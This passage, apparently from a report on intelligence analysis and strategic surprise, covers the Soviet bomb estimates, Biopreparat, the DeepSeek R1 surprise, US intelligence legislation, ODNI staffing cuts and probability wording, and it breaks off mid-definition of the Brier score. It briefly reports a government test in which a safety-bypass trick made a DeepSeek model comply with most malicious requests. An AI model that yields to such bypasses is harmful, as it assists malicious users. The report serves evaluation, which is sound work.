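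The starting figure matters as much as the signs. If only 0.2% of the laboratories belonged to a weapons programme, a laboratory showing two independent signs would still have just an 11% chance of belonging to one. Agencies also rarely know how common a sign is at innocent sites, because they spend their time on suspicious ones. Watching a few ordinary laboratories for comparison would help, although it is hard to justify when staff are short.

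Analysts may find it easier to measure how often a sign accompanies what it is supposed to indicate if the United States has something similar. American companies regularly fly hypersonic test vehicles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directed the agencies to assess whether they could use these flights to calibrate the sensors and warning software meant to detect Chinese and Russian missiles.

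A sign also loses value once the other side knows that analysts watch for it. In December 1995, American officials showed India's government satellite photographs of preparations for a nuclear test, to persuade it to stop. India stopped, but it also learned what the satellites could see. When Indian engineers prepared for the tests of May 1998, they did much of their work at night and returned their equipment to its usual place by morning, and the tests took Washington by surprise.

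### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American analysts had been trying to predict the date for three years, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how their estimates got worse. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could produce one before 1953. In a July 1948 memorandum, the CIA told President Truman that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" but that mid-1953 was the most probable date (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*).

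The Soviet bomb came just under four years before the most probable date given in the July 1948 memorandum, and about ten months before the earliest. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite that memorandum but write that the bomb came at least five years earlier than the estimates had anticipated. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, preferred the ten-month figure and told Congress that he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise.

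The analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the American bomb project, had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. Soviet secrecy soon made this impossible, so they chose something they could measure, which was uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, containing at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore containing 1 or 2%. Prewar surveys suggested that the Soviets had little even of this low-grade ore, and the analysts concluded that a shortage would hold the programme back.

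They also had a very good indicator to the contrary. In December 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and according to Steury there was no non-nuclear use for so much of it. Each month's shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

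In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that this much calcium seemed to indicate two large reactors for making plutonium. But they reasoned that the Soviets did not have enough uranium to supply them, so the programme must be going badly. The following month, the source obtained shipping papers showing three rail cars of calcium leaving for a known uranium plant near Moscow. Later that year the CIA tested samples and confirmed that the calcium was suitable. The estimated date moved later even though the evidence for a large programme had become stronger.

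The analysts mistakenly treated the uranium estimate as a fact. They should have doubted that the Soviets were short of uranium when they saw evidence that would be very unlikely if that were true. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of. Steury mentions two explanations. One is hubris, and the other is that scientists used to hard data may have distrusted reports from secret sources.

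Two other assumptions made things worse. The analysts expected the Soviets to need about as long as the Americans had, although the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work, and spies inside the American project saved them a year or two, according to Burr (2009), a historian who edited a collection of the declassified documents. Some of the indicators also belonged to a route that the Soviets had not taken. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the CIA knew the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale, but not that they had chosen to make their plutonium in a graphite reactor instead. A list of indicators should cover every practical route to a weapon, including those that the analyst's own country rejected.

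The bomb also got surprisingly little attention. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury found that none was devoted to Soviet atomic energy.

The United States did much better at detecting the test itself. In 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, had told the air force to build a detection system, while analysts still thought a test was years away. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The air force could tolerate the false alarms because each one led only to more sampling and laboratory work. The samples from alert 112 confirmed an explosion, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Burr notes that three days earlier CIA analysts had issued a paper that still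 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

The detection system could not give the government time to prepare. The loss of the American nuclear monopoly helped prompt a plan the next spring for a huge increase in military spending. Burr also cites evidence that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

### Weapons work hidden in civilian biology

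Uranium and plutonium have few uses besides bombs and reactors, but a vaccine factory has the same microbes, growth tanks and biologists as a weapons programme. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union took advantage of this overlap by setting up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons.

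Western governments did have suspicions. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. During the 1980s the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but its analysts did not know how large the programme was or how much of it was in civilian institutes.

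Western agencies learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 while visiting Paris. He described a programme far larger than they had believed, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague. A second senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992 and confirmed much of this. Historians now estimate that tens of thousands of people were involved. American and British inspectors who visited some of the sites in 1991 knew by then what to ask about, but still met evasions and denials.

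An analyst looking for a similar programme today could consider several signs, each of which also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it could show | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Growth tanks much larger than sales would justify | Capacity to produce germs in bulk | Spare capacity for an epidemic, or a failed business |
| Equipment for making and testing fine airborne particles | Interest in infecting people through the air | Inhaled medicines, or research on defences |
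| Military officers in charge of a civilian institute | A military purpose | An army vaccine programme |
| Experts on a dangerous germ who stop publishing | Secret work | Commercial secrecy, or the end of a grant |
| An unusual outbreak near the site | An accident with a germ kept there | A natural outbreak |

The most useful signs are hard to explain if a company is honest, such as a vaccine maker operating for ten years without selling vaccines. Even a good set of signs usually justifies only a closer look. The Soviet case suggests that secret human sources are more useful against a biological programme than satellites or scientific journals. But a single defector can lie or exaggerate, as the false reports about Iraqi mobile laboratories showed. Pasechnik's account was easier to trust because he had run an institute and a second insider later supported it.

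### AI programmes and the DeepSeek surprise

A foreign AI programme is easier to detect than a biological one because large-scale training takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Judging what the programme can do is harder than detecting it.

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought or made | Roughly how much computing power is available | How efficiently engineers use it, or what they rent abroad or smuggle in |
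| Electricity and construction | The size of a data centre and when it will open | What the computers are doing |
| Staff | Which laboratories have the skills, and whether researchers are moving to military institutes | Whether their work is succeeding |
| Publications | The methods a laboratory has mastered | Anything it keeps secret |
| Tests of released models | The least that the laboratory can do | Unreleased models, and how a government plans to use them |

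These signs are also linked, because chip purchases, electricity use and construction all increase when a company builds a data centre, whether it wants to train a military system or recommend videos. A halt in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. But a company may also stop publishing to protect its profits.

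In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said outperformed o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, on several tests. DeepSeek also appeared to have spent far less than its American rivals. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. On 27 January the American chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

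Much of the information was public. The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese media had published detailed profiles of DeepSeek since 2023 and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, had China's largest scheme for helping AI developers pay for computing power, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. Reports suggest that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

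These signs look stronger in hindsight than they were. Chinese media praised many start-ups, and Hangzhou supported many AI companies, so neither sign would have singled out DeepSeek. The best sign did not come until late December 2024, when DeepSeek published a technical paper on V3, the model from which it built R1. The paper gave details of the training method and the computing time used, so anyone who read and understood it had a month's notice.

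Langan Riekhof and Lin write that R1 did not shock most AI researchers, and that it surprised policymakers because they seldom talked to those researchers. The Cipher Brief, however, reports that many leading AI developers were also surprised. Both could be right, since specialists who followed Chinese research closely were probably less surprised than executives. What American intelligence agencies knew and reported is still largely secret, so the public record cannot settle whether analysts missed the signs or officials overlooked their reports.

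Many observers also wrongly assumed that American export controls, which limited China's access to the best chips, would limit how good Chinese models could be. DeepSeek's engineers compensated by writing software that made better use of the chips they had. Analysts had made the same kind of mistake in 1949, when they knew that the Soviets lacked high-grade uranium ore but underestimated what the Soviets could do with poor ore. A shortage of one input is a good reason to expect delay, but analysts should also ask how a capable engineer would work around it and look for signs of that.

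### Learning what companies know

Open-source intelligence is the cheapest way to follow most of this. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that scientific papers, patents and international commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the main difficulty is sorting through them. This is true of technology that companies want to sell, but open sources did not give ample warning of the Soviet bomb or of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Analysts should therefore be wary of concluding that nothing is happening because they have found nothing in print.

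In the United States, the CIA has a central open-source unit and several other agencies have their own. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 for a separate open-source agency, because organisations built to steal secrets tend to undervalue information they can get without stealing it. A separate agency could hire people without the highest security clearances and buy new data faster. But it would also add another office whose findings had to reach the all-source analysts, and before the attack on Pearl Harbor information was spread among too many offices. A cheaper first step would be to find out what the government spends now. The House Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill would make ODNI report how much money and how many staff each agency devotes to open-source work, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*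 (2026).

Companies hold some of the most useful information, which is neither secret nor published. Chip makers know who is ordering what, cloud providers know who is renting large amounts of computing power, and AI developers can see foreign users trying to copy their models. American analysts who want to question these companies face what The Cipher Brief calls onerous bureaucratic hurdles, because their agencies treat direct contact with domestic industry as foreign intelligence collection.

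The rules exist because Americans do not want their spy agencies watching them, and companies have their own reasons to keep their distance, such as foreign customers who might leave. But these concerns apply much less to a conversation about the state of a technology that includes no customer information. A government could allow such conversations under a general approval and keep the strict review for requests about named people or firms.

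Analysts should check what companies tell them as carefully as they would check a secret source. An AI developer that wants subsidies or lighter regulation gains by exaggerating a foreign rival's progress, and one that is raising money may prefer to understate it. Asking several companies helps correct for these biases only if the companies' interests differ.

Governments can test AI models themselves rather than rely on others' claims. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using 19 sets of tests. The American models did better overall, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. When the center used a common trick for getting around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious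 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

This is much better evidence about capability than a press profile or a count of chips. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the center did not need the company's permission to test them. But such tests come after release, so they give little warning of the model being tested. They can also underrate a model if the testers do not know how to get its best performance. The Department of Commerce also promotes American AI abroad, which gives it an interest in the result. Publishing the methods lets outsiders check for bias.

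### What US law requires

Congress can also decide what agencies watch. It passed the 2026 intelligence authorization act as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which President Trump signed into law on 18 December 2025. The act gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to develop a strategy for coordinating the collection and analysis of foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, and for sharing it with the departments that handle regulation, public health and export controls. Those departments can often act on warnings when intelligence agencies cannot.

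The act emphasizes biotechnology. Six agencies must each name a senior official for it, and the director must plan how to declassify information about biological threats and share it with allies and private companies. The National Intelligence Council must produce a National Intelligence Estimate on China's progress in biotechnology within a year, by 18 December 2026. The council has lost staff and has had trouble getting help from the CIA.

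The act's AI provisions mostly cover the agencies' own use. They require standards for testing the models the agencies run and the removal of DeepSeek's application from their national security systems, with an exception for research. The act also repealed an older provision on trends in technologies of strategic importance. The Cipher Brief had recommended almost the opposite, that the council regularly assess which new technologies will matter, to guide collection. A single estimate on Chinese biotechnology will not help anyone anticipate a surprise in another field.

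The 2027 measures are still bills, and Congress may drop or change any of their provisions. The defence act most likely to include them had not passed by mid-November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and senators were still disputing parts of it in early December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The previous year, the House's open-source reforms were dropped from the final law, according to Federal News Network.

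The Senate bill would set up a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It would also start a three-year pilot programme for sharing threat information with leading AI developers, and give outside researchers a place to test the security of AI models. In the accompanying report, the Senate Intelligence Committee asks counterintelligence officials to arrange exchanges in which companies could volunteer what they know about foreign attempts to copy or sabotage their systems. The committee also favours faster security clearances, which would let the government tell the companies what to look for.

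Another Senate provision would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology. The committee wants the National Intelligence Council to write each assessment and to cover, among other things, the risk that the buyer passes the technology on to China. Unlike most reporting requirements, this would link analysis to a real decision with a fixed date. But the committee's wording covers advanced chips and chip-making equipment as well as AI models, and if it applied to every such licence, the small council could have little time for anything else. A threshold based on the size of the sale would keep the benefit and take up much less of the council's time.

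Besides the spending figures, the House bill would promote the sharing of open-source material between agencies and build it into how they plan collection, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), which approved the bill on 20 July. The bill would also strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats and increase funding for the agencies' use of advanced AI models.

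## Hiring technical analysts and deciding where they sit

DeepSeek's technical paper was a useful warning only to readers who could understand it. Governments find it hard to hire analysts who can, and even harder to keep them. They also have to decide whether to spread these analysts among the agencies or gather them in one place. The United States changed its approach to this in 2004 and again in 2025.

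### Why experts are hard to hire and keep

Median pay for software engineers at AI companies exceeds $500,000 a year, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses could normally raise the total only to $250,600. Intelligence agencies can pay scientists and engineers more, but not enough to compete with AI companies. An engineer who left a typical AI job for one at the $250,600 ceiling would give up about $500,000 over two years and $5 million over twenty, so it is much easier to recruit engineers for a short term than for a career.

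Many technologists seem willing to take a temporary pay cut. In December 2025 the government announced the US Tech Force, which offers about 1,000 fellows technical jobs in federal agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, though these don't commit anyone to taking a job. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. An analyst who owns Nvidia stock should not be assessing China's demand for chips, but this rule costs people with start-up shares far more than it costs university researchers.

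Anyone who will read secret intelligence also needs a security clearance. Investigators examine the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which usually takes many months for a Top Secret clearance. AI researchers can expect a longer wait than most, because many grew up abroad or work with foreign co-authors. If a tenth of the remaining candidates took other jobs each month, 73% would still be waiting after three months, but only 39% after nine. Those who left would probably be the ones with the best offers.

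In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, concluded that none of its intelligence proposals would work without substantial clearance reform. Its *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* urged agencies to accept each other's clearances and to use AI to shorten investigations. In January 2025 a Special Competitive Studies Project memo, *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, proposed moving technical applicants to the front of the queue and letting people who leave stay eligible for a clearance, so that they could return as advisers. A simpler step would be to start new recruits on open-source work, which needs no clearance, while they wait for theirs.

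Experts who join an intelligence agency lose touch with their field because they work in secure rooms where they cannot bring a phone or laptop, and they need permission to publish. In a field that changes as fast as AI, someone who stops talking to researchers may be out of date within a year or two. No public figures show how quickly analysts' knowledge goes out of date, but the Special Competitive Studies Project thought the problem serious enough to recommend sending intelligence officers to companies and AI laboratories for a year or two at a time.

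The way agencies promote people can also lead analysts to leave. Cardillo (2010), then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described an organisation that judged itself by how quickly it answered officials and almost never refused a request. It neglected problems that might cause a crisis in ten years because nobody was asking about them. This culture favours a generalist who can write on any subject by the next morning over a specialist who spends months on one technology. In many offices, analysts also have to become managers to earn more. The CIA created a separate senior track for experts in 2000, and other agencies could copy it cheaply.

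Technical skill does not guarantee good judgement. Physicists and engineers misjudged the Soviet bomb, for example. An office that hires scientists should pair them with people who know the country under study and how to evaluate its secrets.

### Where they can work

Technical analysts can sit in four kinds of place, and each makes some parts of the job easier and others harder.

| Place | Access | Independence | Speed |
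|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency | Good access to its own secrets and to the officials it serves | Weak when its department wants a particular weapon or budget | Fast for its own department, slow for others |
| A central office | Can see across agencies, if they cooperate | Free of any one department's interests, but close to the president | Slow when many agencies must agree |
| A laboratory or testing institute | Has equipment and working scientists, but may lack secret reports | Depends on who funds it | Fast once it has something to test |
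| An outside research centre | Has wide contacts, but usually no secrets | Can publish unwelcome findings, but may need to please donors | Fast on public information, but officials may not read it |

Analysts inside a department learn what its officials need to know, and the officials come to trust them. But the department's interests can bias its estimates. During the missile gap debate, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates of how many the Soviet Union would have. A central office can compare estimates from different departments if it employs someone who understands them.

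Testing institutes are particularly useful for AI, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's tests of DeepSeek's models showed. But no statute authorises the centre, so a new administration could close it or change its purpose. Mahmood wants Congress to give the centre and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats a legal basis and more money, and to make both hubs for anticipating developments in AI. Neither is an intelligence agency, so they would still need someone to bring them relevant classified information.

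The American military avoids having to choose a single place for its analysts by sending questions about submarines to the Office of Naval Intelligence and questions about tanks to the National Ground Intelligence Center, wherever the questions come from. Cardillo wrote that this was revolutionary when the Pentagon introduced it in the 1990s and that people later took it for granted. He had less success persuading his staff to rely on agencies outside the military, because they doubted those agencies would respond quickly enough when a general needed an answer. He suspected that the other agencies feared the Pentagon would swamp them with requests.

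Governments could assign each emerging technology to a lead agency in the same way. This would be cheaper than having every agency hire its own AI specialists, and would give those specialists colleagues to argue with. Other agencies could then all repeat the lead agency's mistakes, so at least one other office should be able to challenge it. For most large governments, the best starting point is probably to keep specialists in lead agencies and laboratories, with a small central staff that knows who they are and can call on them. A small country may have too few specialists to divide between organizations.

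### Proposals for new offices and fellowships

The 2021 commission wanted an "Emerging Technology Collection Executive" inside the National Intelligence Council to coordinate the collection of scientific and technical intelligence. The post would have addressed a weakness, since collectors divide their attention among many subjects and new technologies have few established advocates. But the executive could have redirected satellites and agents only if the agencies that control them agreed or the director overruled those agencies.

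The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes that the council and ODNI's economic security and emerging technology office regularly compare American and foreign capabilities in important technologies. They would draw on companies' knowledge, brief Congress and the public every year, and use the results to decide what intelligence to collect. The comparison would be the most valuable part of the proposal because intelligence agencies normally study only foreign countries, and officials cannot tell whether a rival is ahead without knowing how their own country is doing. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired both the commission and the project, so similarities between their proposals should not count as independent support.

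A more ambitious option is a separate techno-economic intelligence centre, which would study foreign industries, supply chains and technology together. It would give specialists a professional home and keep them from being reassigned to other crises. But an AI analyst there might rarely meet the analysts who follow China's leaders, and judgements about Chinese AI need both kinds of expertise. The centre would also have to persuade the CIA and other agencies to share their secrets, which ODNI has struggled to do. Having an existing office produce regular assessments would be a cheaper way to find out whether officials use this kind of work.

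The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which is still before Congress, would create a technology fellowship. The CIA and four Defense Department intelligence agencies would each send two employees a year to work outside government for one year. Ten people a year, or 100 after a decade if nobody quits, are too few to change how whole agencies work, but they could be enough to give each agency someone with contacts at an AI company.

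The bill's task force on a Chinese attack on Taiwan is a useful model for a new office. It would be limited to 25 staff, each participating agency would have to appoint a senior liaison officer, and the task force would close after five years. The staff cap and closing date would make it harder for a temporary need to create a permanent bureaucracy. The bill would also abolish several ODNI bodies, including an innovation unit and the post of chief data officer for the intelligence agencies.

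Mahmood also proposes a reserve of technologists who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. This would solve much of the pay problem and some of the isolation problem, but it would make conflicts of interest worse because a reservist might be assessing his employer's competitors.

### September 2001 and the creation of ODNI

The attacks of 11 September 2001 provide the strongest argument for central coordination. In January 2000 the CIA followed two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia. It learned that Mihdhar had a visa to enter the United States and, by March, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. But it did not ask for the men to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI then searched for them but did not find them before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

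In January 2000, an FBI officer working at the CIA drafted a message about Mihdhar's visa, but a CIA colleague told him to hold it, and nobody ever sent it. Rovner and Long (2015) argue in *Did the New Spooks on the Block Really Fix U.S. Intelligence?* that agencies coordinated a good deal before the attacks and that the failures came mainly from human error. The unsent message partly supports their argument, but it also suggests that placing people side by side achieves little if they still need permission to pass on what they see.

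Congress responded in 2004 by creating the post of Director of National Intelligence. Until then, the CIA's director had also been responsible for leading the other intelligence agencies. The new director's office, ODNI, opened in April 2005 and took in the National Intelligence Council and a new National Counterterrorism Center, whose analysts combine reports on terrorism from across the government.

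ODNI had between 1,700 and 2,000 staff in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2020). ODNI said the number had been steady since 2005, while a former CIA officer said it had "ballooned at inception". ODNI's counterterrorism centre had grown from about 500 people to about 1,000 in ten years. If the total was steady, the rest of the office must have shrunk.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

ODNI had just under 2,000 employees when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. By August it had about 1,500, and the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut another 200, according to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). When she left in June 2026, about 1,300 remained.

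Trump then made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, acting director and told him to shrink the office. Within days Pulte had dismissed six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. Figures the administration gave Congress in July showed about 200 departures since 1 June, and congressional aides said the office was little more than half its former size. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* has the fullest account. Later in July, Pulte announced a fifth round of cuts and said he had removed about 30% of the staff. If he was counting from 1,300, about 900 were left, but CNN could not confirm his figure and the office's exact size is secret.

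These numbers overstate what the government as a whole lost, because many of the people who left returned to their home agencies. The counterterrorism centre, the largest part of ODNI, was mostly spared in 2026, so the other parts must have lost a larger share of their staff than ODNI did overall.

The National Intelligence Council lost about 20 people, including the senior officers in charge of analysis on Russia, China and Europe, and its top official went on administrative leave. They were a small part of the total cut, but these officers brought analysts from different agencies together to agree on a joint judgement. Some earlier dismissals followed disputes over particular judgements. A US official told CNN that the council was "severely understaffed" and that agencies' officers now avoided postings to ODNI, which they had once wanted (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, *Trump’s new intelligence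 chief takes over an office in turmoil*). Congress has ordered an estimate on Chinese biotechnology, which the council will have to produce without the senior officer who oversaw work on China.

Gabbard had also closed the council's Strategic Futures Group, which mainly produced a report on long-term global trends every four years. The group's work was one of the few places where analysis of slow technological change was sure to be read. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 reorganisation says that the group's 2025 draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda, but gives no examples.

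### Duplication and coordination

A smaller ODNI has support in both parties. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a limit of 650 full-time staff, with most of the rest returning to their agencies to do what he calls "real intelligence work" (Suciu (2026)). Mike Casey, who led ODNI's counterintelligence centre and earlier worked for Senate Democrats, agrees that parts of the office had grown too big. Rovner and Long argued a decade earlier that ODNI's headquarters sometimes hindered its centres, which might do as well without it.

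In 2025, ODNI argued that its centres for foreign influence, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity were redundant because the National Intelligence Council already followed proliferation and cyber threats and helped to monitor foreign influence. It planned to move some of the centres' experts to the council. Closing one of two overlapping offices is reasonable as long as the government keeps the other able to do the work, but the 2026 cuts then removed much of the council's own staff.

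The savings from these changes were also small. ODNI estimated that the whole reorganisation would save more than $700 million a year, but its figures for reducing the three centres and moving the intelligence university to the Pentagon add up to $86 million, about 12% of the total.

Opponents of the cuts reply that agencies stop cooperating when nobody makes them. In 2017, when Trump's advisers were considering a similar reduction, Senator Angus King called weakening the office "a truly dangerous decision" and pointed to the coordination failures before September 2001 (MPR News, 2017). The CIA's withdrawal from some of the council's work gives this argument some support. But Reuters' *U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* traces the quarrel to a task force that Gabbard set up to root out politicisation, so the breakdown began before the council's largest staff losses,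 and restoring the staff may not repair it.

Casey complained that officials had "just fired people" without rethinking what the office does. Some of its tasks are dull but hard to hand to any single agency, such as setting common security standards for rooms used for classified work so that people from different agencies can work in them. A former ODNI official told PBS in August 2025 that a review of the office's size was fair but that nobody had defined its new mission. Deciding on the tasks first would have shown which posts were really duplicates.

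Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, is trying to reverse some of the cuts. He wants to return ODNI to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies, according to Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026). Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) quotes an NBC News report that he has asked some former staff to come back, starting with officers on loan from other agencies. These officers are easier to get back than people who have left government, but their agencies can refuse to lend them or can recall them during the next dispute. A few permanent posts on the council would make it less vulnerable to this. Clayton also has less time for the job than his predecessors, since he chairs a White House group on AI and in November became acting national cyber director (MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber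 Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*).

### Evidence that coordination improved judgements

ODNI's defenders point to the absence of another attack on the scale of September 2001. Rovner and Long answer that most of al-Qaeda's leaders were dead, in prison or on the run by the time the office opened. They accept that the counterterrorism centre has largely succeeded, but note that it grew out of an organisation that existed more than a year before the 2004 law. They credit its success mainly to managing counterterrorism policy rather than to combining intelligence.

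More direct evidence comes from ODNI's attempt to raise the quality of written analysis. In 2007 it issued common standards that require analysts to explain their evidence and uncertainty, and had evaluators grade reports against them. Cardillo wrote in 2010 that scores at the Defense Intelligence Agency had steadily improved on most of the standards, according to both the agency's own board and ODNI's evaluators. He published no figures, and as a senior manager he had an interest in the result. The scores also measured whether reports followed the standards rather than whether their conclusions were correct. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the system assumes graders can apply the standards consistently, which is open to question.

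Information did become easier to find. Cardillo describes A-Space, a shared online workspace where analysts could see some sensitive reports without first proving that they needed them. Before, they could hardly ask for a report they did not know existed. Easier access addressed part of what went wrong in 2000 and 2001, although Rovner and Long wonder whether the same push to share made it easier for Edward Snowden, a contractor, to take so many secret documents in 2013.

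Borek (2017) states in a doctoral dissertation that intelligence failures were no less frequent a decade after the reform. That is weak evidence against ODNI, because the public learns of only some failures and analysts may have faced harder questions after the reform. The office probably made analysis better documented and easier to share. But no public study has compared the accuracy of judgements before and after 2005, so nobody can say with confidence how much accuracy the recent cuts have put at risk.

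## Stating judgements as probabilities and keeping score

Nobody knows whether American intelligence analysis became more accurate after 2005, partly because agencies seldom check their judgements against what happened. Often they could not, because analysts word many judgements too vaguely to be called right or wrong.

### How vague words hide error

In 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, of the CIA's estimates office, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled answering that his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, but the phrase was too vague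 for that to prove the estimate wrong.

Ten years later, similar wording misled President Kennedy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, privately gave Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but told Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were good, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed within days.

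Kent's remedy was a table that tied each phrase to a range of probabilities. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* (2014) gives the range for "almost certain" as 93%, give or take 6 points, and for "probable" as 75%, give or take 12. The United States and Britain now each have a seven-step scale. ODNI's directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out the American scale, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) includes the British one, called the Probability Yardstick.

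| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

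The British scale has gaps between its ranges and no term for exactly 50%. The American and British scales also differ in the middle. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so someone reading both countries' reports could think the analysts disagree when they don't.

### Probability and confidence

A probability measures how likely something is, while confidence measures how good the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, with high confidence. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a general's loyalties might also put the chance of his joining a coup at 50%, but one good report could change that estimate greatly.

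The difference matters to an official deciding whether to act now or wait. Suppose analysts put the chance of an invasion at 60% and expect new satellite images tomorrow. If the images are equally likely to raise the estimate to 90% or lower it to 30%, waiting a day may be worthwhile. If they could move it only to 62% or 58%, waiting would help very little. The possible new estimates average 60% in both cases, because analysts who expect tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it today.

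Agencies often confuse how likely a claim is with how strong the evidence for it is. In January 2017, US agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. It included a seven-step scale of probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had only "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or the sources were weaker.

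ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, and it does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. In a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University found that agencies used different criteria for these levels and that most reports seemed to use "moderate". They also noted that some combinations make no sense, such as low confidence in a prediction that a country will almost certainly invade tomorrow.

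The British guidance is clearer. It bases confidence on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Under the guidance, analysts should also explain, where they can, what would raise their confidence. That explanation may be the most useful part for an official, because it shows what to collect or wait for.

### The Brier score

When analysts give numbers, anyone can score them later. For N forecasts, let f be each stated probability and o the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

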